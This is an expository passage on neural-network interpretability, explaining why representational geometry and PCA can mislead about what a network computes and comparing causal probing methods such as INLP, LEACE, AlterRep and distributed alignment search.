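A language model's outputs do not fix the angles between its word vectors, and the same is true of activations in hidden layers. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much the activations of a two-layer linear network can vary without changing its outputs. The network multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ to get the activation h = W₁x, then multiplies h by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes every activation from h to Qh but leaves every output the same, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q.

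The effect shows up in the representational similarity matrix (RSM). If the columns of H are the activations for P inputs, the RSM is HᵀH, a P-by-P table whose entry for inputs i and j is the dot product hᵢ·hⱼ. The RSM determines all the distances between activations, because the squared distance between hᵢ and hⱼ is hᵢ·hᵢ + hⱼ·hⱼ − 2hᵢ·hⱼ. Rotating the activations leaves the RSM unchanged, but multiplying them by a general Q changes it to HᵀQᵀQH.

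Braun and colleagues derived a formula for every pair of matrices that reaches the lowest possible training error. The geometry is almost unconstrained across most of these solutions. In one example, a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, and the formula allows a solution in which the items' activations form the shape of an elephant. The outputs are all correct and the RSM is highly structured, but the structure has nothing to do with the hierarchy. Conversely, keeping W₁ and changing W₂ gives a network with identical activations but a different function. Neither function nor geometry determines the other, which Theiss, Saxe and others call a double dissociation.

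This affects standard methods of comparing networks. Braun and colleagues moved networks step by step through the set of solutions without changing what they computed. A linear decoder fitted to the initial activations soon stopped working. When at least one of two networks came from the unconstrained solutions, the correlation between their representational similarity matrices (RSMs) varied unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function.

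They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any image. This result is weaker than the linear one, because the exact outputs can change while the labels stay the same.

### Two ways to solve XOR

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies changes to a network that leave its outputs exactly the same. The networks have one hidden layer, and their output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' activities. The RSM is the sum of vⱼvⱼᵀ over all hidden neurons, where the vector vⱼ lists neuron j's activity on each input.

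They prove that a broad class of output-preserving changes to the weights acts on the activations through just three operations. The first adds a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero, or a group of neurons whose effects cancel, which adds to the RSM without changing the network's output. The second duplicates a neuron and halves the outgoing weight of each copy, which doubles the neuron's contribution to the RSM. The third rescales a neuron. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weight by 3 keeps the network's output the same but makes the neuron's contribution to the RSM nine times as large.

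Theiss and colleagues demonstrated the consequences on XOR, the task of reporting whether two inputs, each −1 or +1, have opposite signs. They trained 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLU neurons each from random starting weights, and 296 learned the task almost perfectly. These fell into two families. The output depends on the difference between the inputs in 140 of the networks and on their sum in the other 156.

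Networks A and B are one solution from each family, rescaled to give whole numbers. Network A has the neurons n₁ = ReLU(u) and n₂ = ReLU(u + 1), where u = (x₂ − x₁)/2, and outputs 4n₁ − 2n₂ + 1. Network B has the neurons n₁ = ReLU(s + 1) and n₂ = ReLU(s), where s = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and outputs 2n₁ − 4n₂ − 1. In both, a positive output means that x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs.

| Input | Activation in A | Activation in B | Output of both |
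|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | −1 |

Network A puts the two same-sign inputs at a single point and keeps the opposite-sign inputs apart. Network B does the reverse. The off-diagonal entries of their RSMs have a correlation of −0.03. An analyst comparing the RSMs would conclude that the networks have nothing in common, although they give the same answer to every question in the task.

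Geometry can differ even between networks that compute the same function. A and B don't show this, because they give different outputs for (0, 0), an input that never occurs in the task. A outputs −1 and B outputs 1, so their geometries could be said to correctly reflect two different functions. But suppose we copy both of B's neurons into A, set the copies' outgoing weights to zero, and multiply their incoming weights and biases by 3. The enlarged network gives exactly the same output as A for every possible input. Its RSM, however, is A's plus nine times B's, so it has a correlation of only 0.08 with A's, even though the two networks compute the same function, and 0.99 with B's.

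Theiss and colleagues prove that, for a fixed function, the range of possible correlations between the network's RSM and a fixed comparison RSM widens as the network gets more neurons, until it reaches a limit that does not depend on the function. With a hundred typical images of at least 99 pixels each, 4,949 neurons more than the function needs are enough to bring the correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. The comparison RSM can come from any source, including brain recordings.

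### Conditions that restore the link

Theiss and colleagues built these enlarged networks by hand, and training may rarely produce anything like them. They also looked for conditions under which the function does determine the geometry, as did Braun and colleagues.

One condition under which geometry reflects what a network computes is that the network uses the smallest weights that can compute its function, as measured by the sum of their squares. Suppose a ReLU neuron's incoming weights, including its bias, have length p and its outgoing weights have length q. Scaling the incoming weights up and the outgoing weights down by the same factor changes p and q but not their product c = pq, which sets how strongly the neuron affects the output. For a given c, p² + q² is smallest when p = q = √c. The neuron's activity across the inputs is p times a fixed pattern f, so it contributes p²ffᵀ = cffᵀ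 to the RSM. The same c therefore sets the neuron's contribution to both the RSM and the output. Minimizing the sum of squares also removes neurons that don't contribute to the output from the RSM, because it sets their weights to zero.

Theiss and colleagues prove a general version of this and show that, under further conditions, all minimum-weight networks for a given function have the same RSM, however many spare neurons they have. Every type of XOR solution they found meets these conditions. Networks A and B would still have different RSMs, but only because they compute different functions on inputs other than the four.

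Another condition is robustness to noise in the weights. In the two-layer linear network, noise in W₂ increases the error more when the activations are large, because the noise multiplies them, and noise in W₁ increases it more when W₂ is large. Braun and colleagues show that, with suitably scaled noise, the expected error is smallest when ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² is smallest. Here the columns of X are the inputs, so the sum measures the total size of the activations and the output weights. All solutions that minimize this sum have the same RSM. In the hierarchy task, that RSM reflects the hierarchy, with closely related items having similar activations.

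Requiring robustness to noise in the inputs does not determine how the hidden layer is arranged, because this robustness depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every arrangement. Requiring good performance on new data does not determine the arrangement either. Braun and colleagues therefore conclude that good generalisation does not show that a network's geometry reflects the task.

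Theiss and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring about ordinary training. Gradient descent often favours small weights even without explicit regularisation, and their digit network, which started from small weights, initially had an RSM that clearly reflected the ten digits. But they treat this as a tendency that needs checking in each case. Their theorems also apply only to shallow networks, and they do not claim to have covered every way of changing the weights without changing the function.

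A researcher can check for the problem by repeating the analysis on networks trained from different random weights, and on copies of a network with added, duplicated or rescaled neurons. If the conclusion changes while the outputs stay the same, it was not about the function the network computes. Adding noise to the weights gives some indication of whether a network has much unnecessary structure. In the digit experiments, networks with added or rescaled neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals as the noise grew. Duplicating neurons did less harm because the noise across the duplicates partly averaged out.

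### Why large variance need not mean importance

Even in a network that nobody has tampered with, the features that take up the most variance may give a poor picture of the computation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using features designed to play equally important roles. The small network mentioned earlier, in which an easy feature took up over 50% of the variance and a hard one about 5%, comes from this paper.

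Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd, and the remaining 27 entries were noise. The two features were statistically independent, and the network had a separate output for each. To measure a feature's share of the variance, the experimenters fitted a linear regression that predicted every neuron's activity from the feature's value, and recorded the fraction of the total variance it explained.

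The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. An analyst watching only the variance could have thought that the network was still learning the easy feature.

The gap arises partly because features that a network learns first tend to take up more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest of the explanation is how the network computes the hard feature. An odd-or-even sum can be broken into intermediate steps in several ways, each with its own pattern of activity, and a regression on the final answer misses much of that activity. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement, crediting the hard feature with all the variance explained by the 16 possible combinations of its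 four inputs. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but the gap vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first.

The 5% figure therefore understates how much of the layer's activity relates to the hard feature. But an analyst would normally not know which 16 combinations to look for, so the figure does not understate the risk to them.

Apart from the effect of complexity, features also tend to take up more variance when they are more common in the training data or come earlier in a transformer's output. The size of the bias depends on the architecture, the task and the training algorithm, and some combinations of these reverse it.

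In follow-up work, Lampinen and colleagues compared networks using such representations. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard task did not even look particularly similar to each other. Among networks trained on several tasks at once, those trained only on hard tasks resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs more than they resembled each other.

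This is a problem for neuroscience, where researchers often treat the similarity between two people's brain activity as the highest similarity any model could achieve, and attribute the differences to noise. If brains have similar biases, some of that "noise" may be important computation that each brain represents in its own way. A model could then reach the supposed maximum without being able to do the hard tasks.

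The two-feature network's geometry looks like the easy-only network's because the two networks share a computation. Lampinen and colleagues do not conclude that the geometry misrepresents the features it shows.

They also give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Decrypting the result of any step gives the correct intermediate value, but the encrypted numbers have no simple relation to the quantities they stand for. A system can therefore compute reliably with representations whose geometry is almost useless to an observer. Computing this way is very slow, though, so the need for efficiency may push trained networks towards simpler formats.

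To detect this bias, a researcher can keep only the components in the plot, run the rest of the network from there, and check each output separately. In the two-feature network, the top components would preserve the easy answer and lose the hard one. The researcher can also train a linear probe for each output, which can in principle make up for a small signal with a large weight. But most probes penalise large weights, and noise distorts small signals more, so the same bias can return. Both checks require a list of everything the network does, which is easy to write for two outputs and very hard for a language model. Intervening only on directions that PCA has picked out does not remove that requirement.

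### Orthogonality from random concepts

Some geometric findings would appear no matter what the network had learned. Park and colleagues extended their work on the causal inner product to hierarchies such as animal, mammal and dog. They gave each category a vector and predicted that the vector for "animal" would be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They also predicted that sibling categories would form the corners of a polytope, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron. Both predictions held in Google's Gemma-2B.

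Golechha and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same patterns where they should mean nothing. When they made up five categories and filled each with random, unrelated objects, the category vectors were still nearly at right angles in the predicted way and formed polytopes. They got the same result for real animal categories after replacing the model's word vectors with random ones, as in an untrained model.

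Geometry can misrepresent what a network computes partly because random vectors in high dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Gemma-2B's word vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.022, and about 95% of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle.

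The other is whitening, which rescales the word vectors to have identity covariance. Using the causal inner product amounts to doing this. Whitening spreads the vectors as evenly as possible over all directions. If there were as many linearly independent vectors as dimensions, and the analyst did not subtract their average first, whitening would put every pair at exactly 90 degrees, regardless of their original angles. Real vocabularies have many more words than dimensions, so the effect is only approximate.

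Once the word vectors are orthogonal, the result for hierarchies follows from arithmetic. Suppose every word vector has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. Let the parent category have m words and the vector P, their average. Let the child category have k of those words and the vector C, their average. Only words that the two share contribute to the dot product, so

P·C = k × (1/m) × (1/k) = 1/m, and P·P = m × (1/m²) = 1/m.

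Therefore P·(C − P) = 0 for any choice of words. It would hold even if the "animal" category consisted of "teapot", "Tuesday" and "gravel", and "mammal" of "gravel" alone.

The polytopes arise under even weaker conditions. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In 2,048 dimensions, up to 2,049 random points will almost certainly form a simplex, the general version of these shapes.

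Golechha and colleagues also object that the vectors for "joy" and "sadness" came out nearly orthogonal, when opposites ought to point in opposite directions. This objection is less convincing because, in Park and colleagues' scheme, the contrast between sadness and joy corresponds to the difference between the two vectors, which exists whatever the angle between them. The vector for a single category does not have to measure a position on a scale.

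The main objection still stands, but it applies to the evidence and not the theorem. Park and colleagues' prediction is correct for Gemma-2B, but it is also correct for nonsense categories, so observing it does not show that the model organises animals into a hierarchy. Their earlier tests are stronger evidence because they checked each concept's direction against a word pair left out of the estimate. A category of random objects should fail such a test, because the objects already in it give no information about the next one.

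Any claim about the shape of a set of concepts needs three controls: running the same analysis on random categories, running it on random word vectors, and testing whether the structure extends to words that were not used to estimate it.

### Waves from smooth noise

PCA can also produce a pattern that the data do not contain when the data have a natural order, such as moments in time or positions in a text. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) shows that smooth noise with no rhythm can produce components shaped like waves.

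The reason is easiest to see if time forms a loop, with the last moment followed by the first. Suppose each recording drifts smoothly and at random, so that the covariance between two moments depends only on the gap between them. The covariance matrix is then the same whichever moment you start from. PCA's components are the patterns that this matrix stretches or shrinks without changing their shape, and for such a matrix they are sine and cosine waves. Smooth signals change slowly, so the slowest waves have the most variance and become the first components. If time doesn't loop, the components are still approximately waves. Plotting one against another gives an arc or loop, which is easy to mistake for a cycle in the system.

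Dyer and Kording (2023) make the general point in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's work, that methods like PCA optimise a specific statistical property, so their results need not match the explanation that looks most natural.

The same algebra applies to the circles that weekdays form in language models' activations. If the similarity between two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week, and neighbours are the most similar, PCA will put the days on a circle in calendar order. The plot alone is therefore evidence of little more than similar activations for neighbouring days. Experiments in which changing the angle changed the model's answer are much better evidence that the model uses the circle.

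To detect phantom waves, a researcher can run PCA on the real data and on generated random data that is equally smooth but has no rhythm. If the components look alike, the waves are not evidence of an oscillation. There may still be one, so the next step is to look for a rhythm in the original recordings.

### What geometry does constrain

Geometry is still relevant to function. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that several standard similarity measures describe what a linear readout could extract from two networks.

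Suppose both networks receive the same inputs, and choose a target z that assigns a number to each input. For each network, find the linear readout that best matches z, with a penalty on large weights. The first network's readout produces the signal Kz, where K is its RSM, up to a constant, after subtracting the average activation. The second produces K′z. The dot product of the two signals measures how well the readouts agree:

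(Kz)·(K′z) = zᵀKK′z.

If we average over random targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated across inputs, we get the trace of KK′, which is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two tables. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most widely used measures, is this sum scaled so that a network's similarity to itself is 1. A high CKA score therefore means that readouts from the two networks would tend to agree on a randomly chosen target.

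The penalty on the readout's weights also helps to explain the bias towards high variance. Reading out a feature with little variance takes large weights, so the feature contributes little to CKA. Another standard measure, based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), penalises the size of the readout's signal instead. It counts every direction equally, including the many directions in a real network that are mostly noise. A researcher interested in one concept can compute zᵀKK′z for that concept instead of averaging over random targets.

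Harvey and colleagues prove a related result for the Procrustes distance, the distance that remains between two clouds of points after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. If this distance is small for suitably normalised activations, the readouts must agree closely on average. The converse holds only if the two RSMs differ in just a few dimensions.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, tested the link on 58 trained image classifiers, comparing 12,459 pairs of layers. For each pair, they measured how well a simple map could reconstruct each layer's activations from the other's. They also used a technique called stitching, which trains a map to feed one network's activations into the remaining layers of the other, and measured how much of the original accuracy this preserved.

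As reconstruction approached perfection, the probability that stitching preserved more than 95% of the accuracy approached 1, but stitching also often worked when reconstruction was poor. Geometric similarity was thus sufficient for functional similarity but not necessary. This makes sense because two networks can share everything the task requires and still differ in irrelevant details. In fully connected networks, CKA scores closely tracked how well one layer could be reconstructed from another by rotation and scaling (R² = 0.94). The study did not include transformers or language models, or compare fully connected networks with convolutional ones.

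This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that networks with identical activations can compute different functions, because "function" means something different in each result. Stitching tests whether one network's activations contain what the other's later layers need, whereas Braun and colleagues compare the networks' outputs. If two layers have the same geometry, a suitable readout could get the same information from either, but each network's later layers may still use that information differently or ignore it.

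The guarantee also requires a nearly perfect reconstruction. A map that accounts for 95% of a layer's variance may not be enough, because in the network that Lampinen and colleagues trained, the missing 5% could be the entire signal for the hard feature.

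## What does causal probing assume?

Causal probing can detect signals that account for little of a layer's variance, because the researcher judges each part of an activation by its effect on the output rather than its size. But the researcher still has to choose which part to change and what to replace it with. Concept removal deletes a concept from the activation, a counterfactual intervention switches the concept to another value, and an interchange intervention copies in part of the activation from a run on another input.

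### Removing a concept

The simplest removal starts from a linear probe with weights w. The probe's score for an activation h depends on h only through w·h, so subtracting the part of h that lies along w,

h − (w·h / w·w) w,

gives every activation the same score. This is a projection onto the probe's nullspace, the set of points where w·h is zero.

One projection is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the concept in another direction. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its direction until no new probe beats guessing the most common class. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the steps combine into a single projection that removes them all.

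Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to GloVe word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling words associated with men from words associated with women fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can detect, and most of the layers that follow an intervention are not linear.

INLP can also remove too much. Let z be a concept and n something unrelated, each +1 or −1 at random, and let the activation be

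h = (z + n, n).

In the representation (n + z, n), the first coordinate minus the second is z, so a probe with weights (1, −1) predicts z perfectly. Projecting that direction away leaves (n + z/2, n + z/2). A classifier with its threshold at 1 still predicts z correctly in three quarters of cases, so INLP runs a second round, which removes the only remaining direction and leaves (0, 0). Suppose the network's output is the second coordinate, n, which is unrelated to z. Removing z with INLP still appears to destroy the network's performance.

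Mean projection avoids this by removing the direction of the mean difference instead of the direction of a probe's weights. Here the mean difference is (2, 0), so the projection deletes the first coordinate and leaves (0, n). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

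*LEACE* (2023) proves that equal class means are enough to hide a concept from linear predictors. A linear predictor's average output over a class is its output at the class's mean activation, so if all classes have the same mean, its average output is the same for every class. For any convex loss, it can then do no better than a constant guess. The converse also holds, so a concept is hidden from linear predictors exactly when its class means are equal. The guarantee concerns average loss, but as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, a linear score can still carry some information about which of two examples belongs to which class.

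Many edits make the means equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ),

where μ is the average activation, W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and Q keeps only the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the concept. For a concept with two values and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

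r(h) = h − [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / cᵀΣ⁻¹c] c.

The vector c lists the covariance of each coordinate with z and is parallel to the mean difference. In the example, c = (1, 0), Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and the fraction in brackets equals the first coordinate minus the second, which is z. LEACE therefore subtracts z from the first coordinate and leaves (n, n). The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection and 3 for INLP.

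LEACE's edit is the smallest under every inner product at once. This is an advantage over orthogonal projection, which depends on a choice of inner product that a model's outputs often don't determine.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove concepts from BERT in amnesic probing. The table gives their results for all six properties as percentages. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94% because its input included the words it had to predict.

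| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
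| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Ranking the properties by damage gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random directions was almost as harmful. We therefore cannot use the table to rank the properties by importance, and Elazar and colleagues do not claim that we can.

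As a second control for damage to other information, they gave the property's true value back to the network as extra numbers and retrained the final step. If the removal had deleted only the property, this should have restored the accuracy. It did for coarse parts of speech, but accuracy recovered to only 73.8% for grammatical relations. The control somewhat overstates the recovery, since the same extra numbers and retraining raised accuracy by three to four points even when nothing had been removed.

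The kinds of words BERT got wrong are more persuasive evidence. When the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners, such as "the", from 82.3% to 16.6%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Removing random directions left accuracy at 72.9% on conjunctions and 83.5% on determiners, so general damage does not explain the pattern.

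Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties with more precise removal methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The entries are word-prediction accuracies, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
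|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those results are no evidence that BERT uses those two. With the other two methods, removing the property always did more damage than the control. This supports the original conclusion that these properties matter for word prediction, but not the original effect sizes. Removing coarse parts of speech with LEACE lowers performance by about 4 points, compared with 32 in the original experiment, and much of the difference was probably due to damage to other information.

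### Switching a concept to another value

Removing a concept can show that a network needs it, but not how the network uses it. To test how it is used, a researcher can switch the concept to a different value and check whether the output changes as expected for that value. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduces AlterRep, which uses INLP's probes but moves the activation across their boundaries instead of projecting it onto them.

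Let w₁, …, w_k be the directions that INLP finds, scaled to length 1, and let h₀ be what remains of h after their removal. The two edited activations are

h⁺ = h₀ + α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ and h⁻ = h₀ − α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ.

All k probes classify h⁺ as having the concept and h⁻ as lacking it. If α is 1, any component on the wrong side of its boundary is reflected across it, and the others don't change. Ravfogel and colleagues used eight directions and set α to 4, which also makes every component four times as large.

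One study tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose between singular and plural verbs. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" lies outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it agrees with "skater". If an intervention makes the verb's activation encode a position inside the clause, a network that follows English grammar should shift towards "are", which agrees with "officers".

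The probes had to detect relative clauses and not something that accompanies them, so Ravfogel and colleagues used the same words inside and outside a relative clause. For example, "book" is inside one in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All the verbs in these sentences were in the past tense, which made the probes unlikely to pick up singular and plural directly.

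The experimenters then masked "is" or "are" in new sentences, edited the activation at that position in one layer at a time, and measured the probability of the wrong verb relative to the right one. In the middle layers, encoding "inside the clause" raised this probability by up to 14 percentage points. Encoding "outside" lowered it by up to 2 points, but it had started at only 8%. Among sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, the same edit lowered it by up to 16 points.

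The intervention had no significant effect on sentences where both nouns had the same number, or on sentences without a relative clause. Editing random subspaces produced small changes that did not fit the predictions. These results are stronger evidence than a drop in overall accuracy, because an edit that only damaged the activation would probably not improve predictions when made in one direction and worsen them when made in the other. Probes were accurate in every layer, but only edits to the middle layers produced the predicted effects. Ravfogel and colleagues advise caution about the layers where edits had no effect, since later nonlinear layers may transform the edited activation in ways their linear method does not capture.

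### Following the gradient of a probe

AlterRep needs linear probes. Gradient-based interventions work with any probe g that has a gradient. The researcher picks a new value z′ for the concept and a loss L that is small when the probe's prediction matches it. Starting from h′ = h, the researcher repeats the step

h′ ← h′ − η∇L(g(h′), z′),

where η is a small number and the gradient is taken with respect to h′. This is how one trains a network, except that the activation changes and the weights stay fixed.

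*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) applied the method to ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog [was/were] falling". With "were", the sentence means that the woman saw both of them falling, and with "was", it means that she saw the boy and that the dog was falling. Their probes predicted how far apart two words are in the sentence's grammatical tree. They changed BERT's activations until a probe's predictions matched one of the two readings, then had BERT fill in the verb.

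Interventions using a three-layer probe made plural verbs more likely when they favored the reading that requires a plural verb. These effects were significant in layers 6 to 14, among others. Another type of probe, which predicted each word's depth in the tree, was also accurate, but interventions based on it had no consistent effect. None of the probes produced consistent effects in a version of BERT trained to answer questions, even though they decoded grammatical structure from it well.

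Tucker and colleagues explain such results by distinguishing the features the probe uses from those the model uses. The two sets may overlap only partly or not at all. They suggest that the question-answering model may not use grammatical structure, but acknowledge that their results cannot prove this. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) supports their caution. It trained probes with dropout, which randomly hides parts of the activation so that a probe cannot rely on just one copy of the information, and found causal effects in several cases where the earlier method had missed them.

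*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) developed gradient-based interventions into a general method. Later versions, including those tested in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, limit how much each number in the activation can change. This keeps the edited activation close to the original but does not guarantee that it looks like an activation with the new value.

### Interchange interventions and DAS

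A researcher can perform an interchange intervention without a probe. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies part of the source's activation into the base run, and lets the run continue. Predicting the resulting output requires a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. If the copied part corresponds to one of the algorithm's variables, copying it should change the network's output in the same way as copying the variable changes the algorithm's.

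*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example where the obvious choice of parts fails. A network reports whether two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its activation (h₁, h₂) is the point (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The hypothesis is that the algorithm stores p and q separately and then combines them. Copying p from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) gives the algorithm p = 1 and q = 1, so the network should answer "true".

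| Run | (h₁, h₂) | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | True |
| Base with h₁ from the source | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | False |
| Base with p copied after undoing the rotation | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | True |

Copying the first neuron gives the wrong answer, even though the network computes with p and q. The answer is right if the researcher rotates both activations back by 20 degrees, copies the first coordinate and then restores the rotation.

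Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training. Let R be a rotation matrix, and let D be a matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The new activation is

h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source],

so k rotated coordinates come from the source and the rest from the base. Training adjusts R to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's over many pairs of inputs, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

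*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then searches for its variables in the activations. In the original method, the researcher also has to choose k, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns it.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that takes two pairs of objects and reports whether the pairs are either both matching or both mismatched. DAS found an alignment between the network and an algorithm that checks each pair separately and then combines the results. This alignment had 100% IIA, while the best one they found using groups of individual neurons had 73%.

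A perfect score can still be misleading about what a variable represents. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second rotation split the same subspace into parts for the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%, so the subspace was closer to a record of the two words than to a stored judgement about them. Trying the same split on the comparisons in the four-object network failed, with a score of about 51%, roughly chance.

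Geiger and colleagues ran distributed alignment search (DAS) on untrained networks that performed at chance on the four-object task. DAS could not raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in small networks, but it did in networks whose hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A high IIA therefore means less when DAS can search a large space of random structure.

### Editing the sentence instead

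All these methods change activations directly, so it is hard to be sure that only the intended concept has changed. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) changed the input instead. Their program takes a Spanish sentence such as "El programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code), makes the programmer female, and adjusts the words that have to agree, producing "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The network then computes its own activations for both sentences.

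The average difference between the paired activations estimates the causal effect of gender. The ordinary difference in means, between all sentences with masculine nouns and all those with feminine nouns, also includes the effects of anything that accompanies gender, such as topic. The paired estimates agreed closely across two collections of Spanish text, while the ordinary ones varied more. Probes also relied on what accompanies gender. They predicted gender from whole-sentence activations with over 90% accuracy in ordinary text, but with only about 60% accuracy once Amini and colleagues added the edited sentences.

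Editing sentences doesn't require finding the concept's direction first, and the network produces the activations from real text. But the edited text can be odd. For example, changing the gender in a sentence about a woman giving birth to six babies produces a sentence about a man giving birth to them. The editing program also makes mistakes, and a native speaker judged only 73 of 100 sampled edits accurate.

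The bigger limitation is that a sentence edit changes everything downstream of the edited words, so it can show that gender affects an activation or a prediction, but not which layer or direction carries the effect. In the toy network from the first section, with activation (3z, z) and the second coordinate as output, changing the input flips both coordinates, so it cannot show which one determines the output. Some concepts cannot be edited separately. The Spanish word for "bridge" is always masculine, so Amini and colleagues restricted the gender experiments to nouns for people and animals.

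Sentence edits can also be used to judge activation edits. Amini and colleagues added the average effect of gender or number to the original sentence's activation, then compared the resulting predictions with those for the edited sentence. On average, the activation edit more than halved the gap between the predictions for the original and edited sentences. Adding the ordinary mean difference worked about as well, so pairing each sentence with its edited version helped little here.

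### Three perfect probes for one concept

In the same toy network, probes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1) all classify z perfectly. Removing each probe's direction from the activation (3, 1) leads to three different conclusions.

| Probe removed | Activation | Output (originally 1) | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | The network does not use z |
| (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 0 | It uses z, through the second coordinate |
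| (3, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | It uses z, mostly through the first coordinate |

Causal probing assumes that the probe has found information the network uses, which the probe's accuracy cannot establish. A linear probe also assumes that the concept lies in a flat subspace, while a flexible probe risks learning the task itself. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* gives the extreme case of an image-captioning system in which a language model learns to describe pictures from the activations of a frozen image network. The language model is in effect an enormous probe, and its fluent captions do not show that the image network can write captions.

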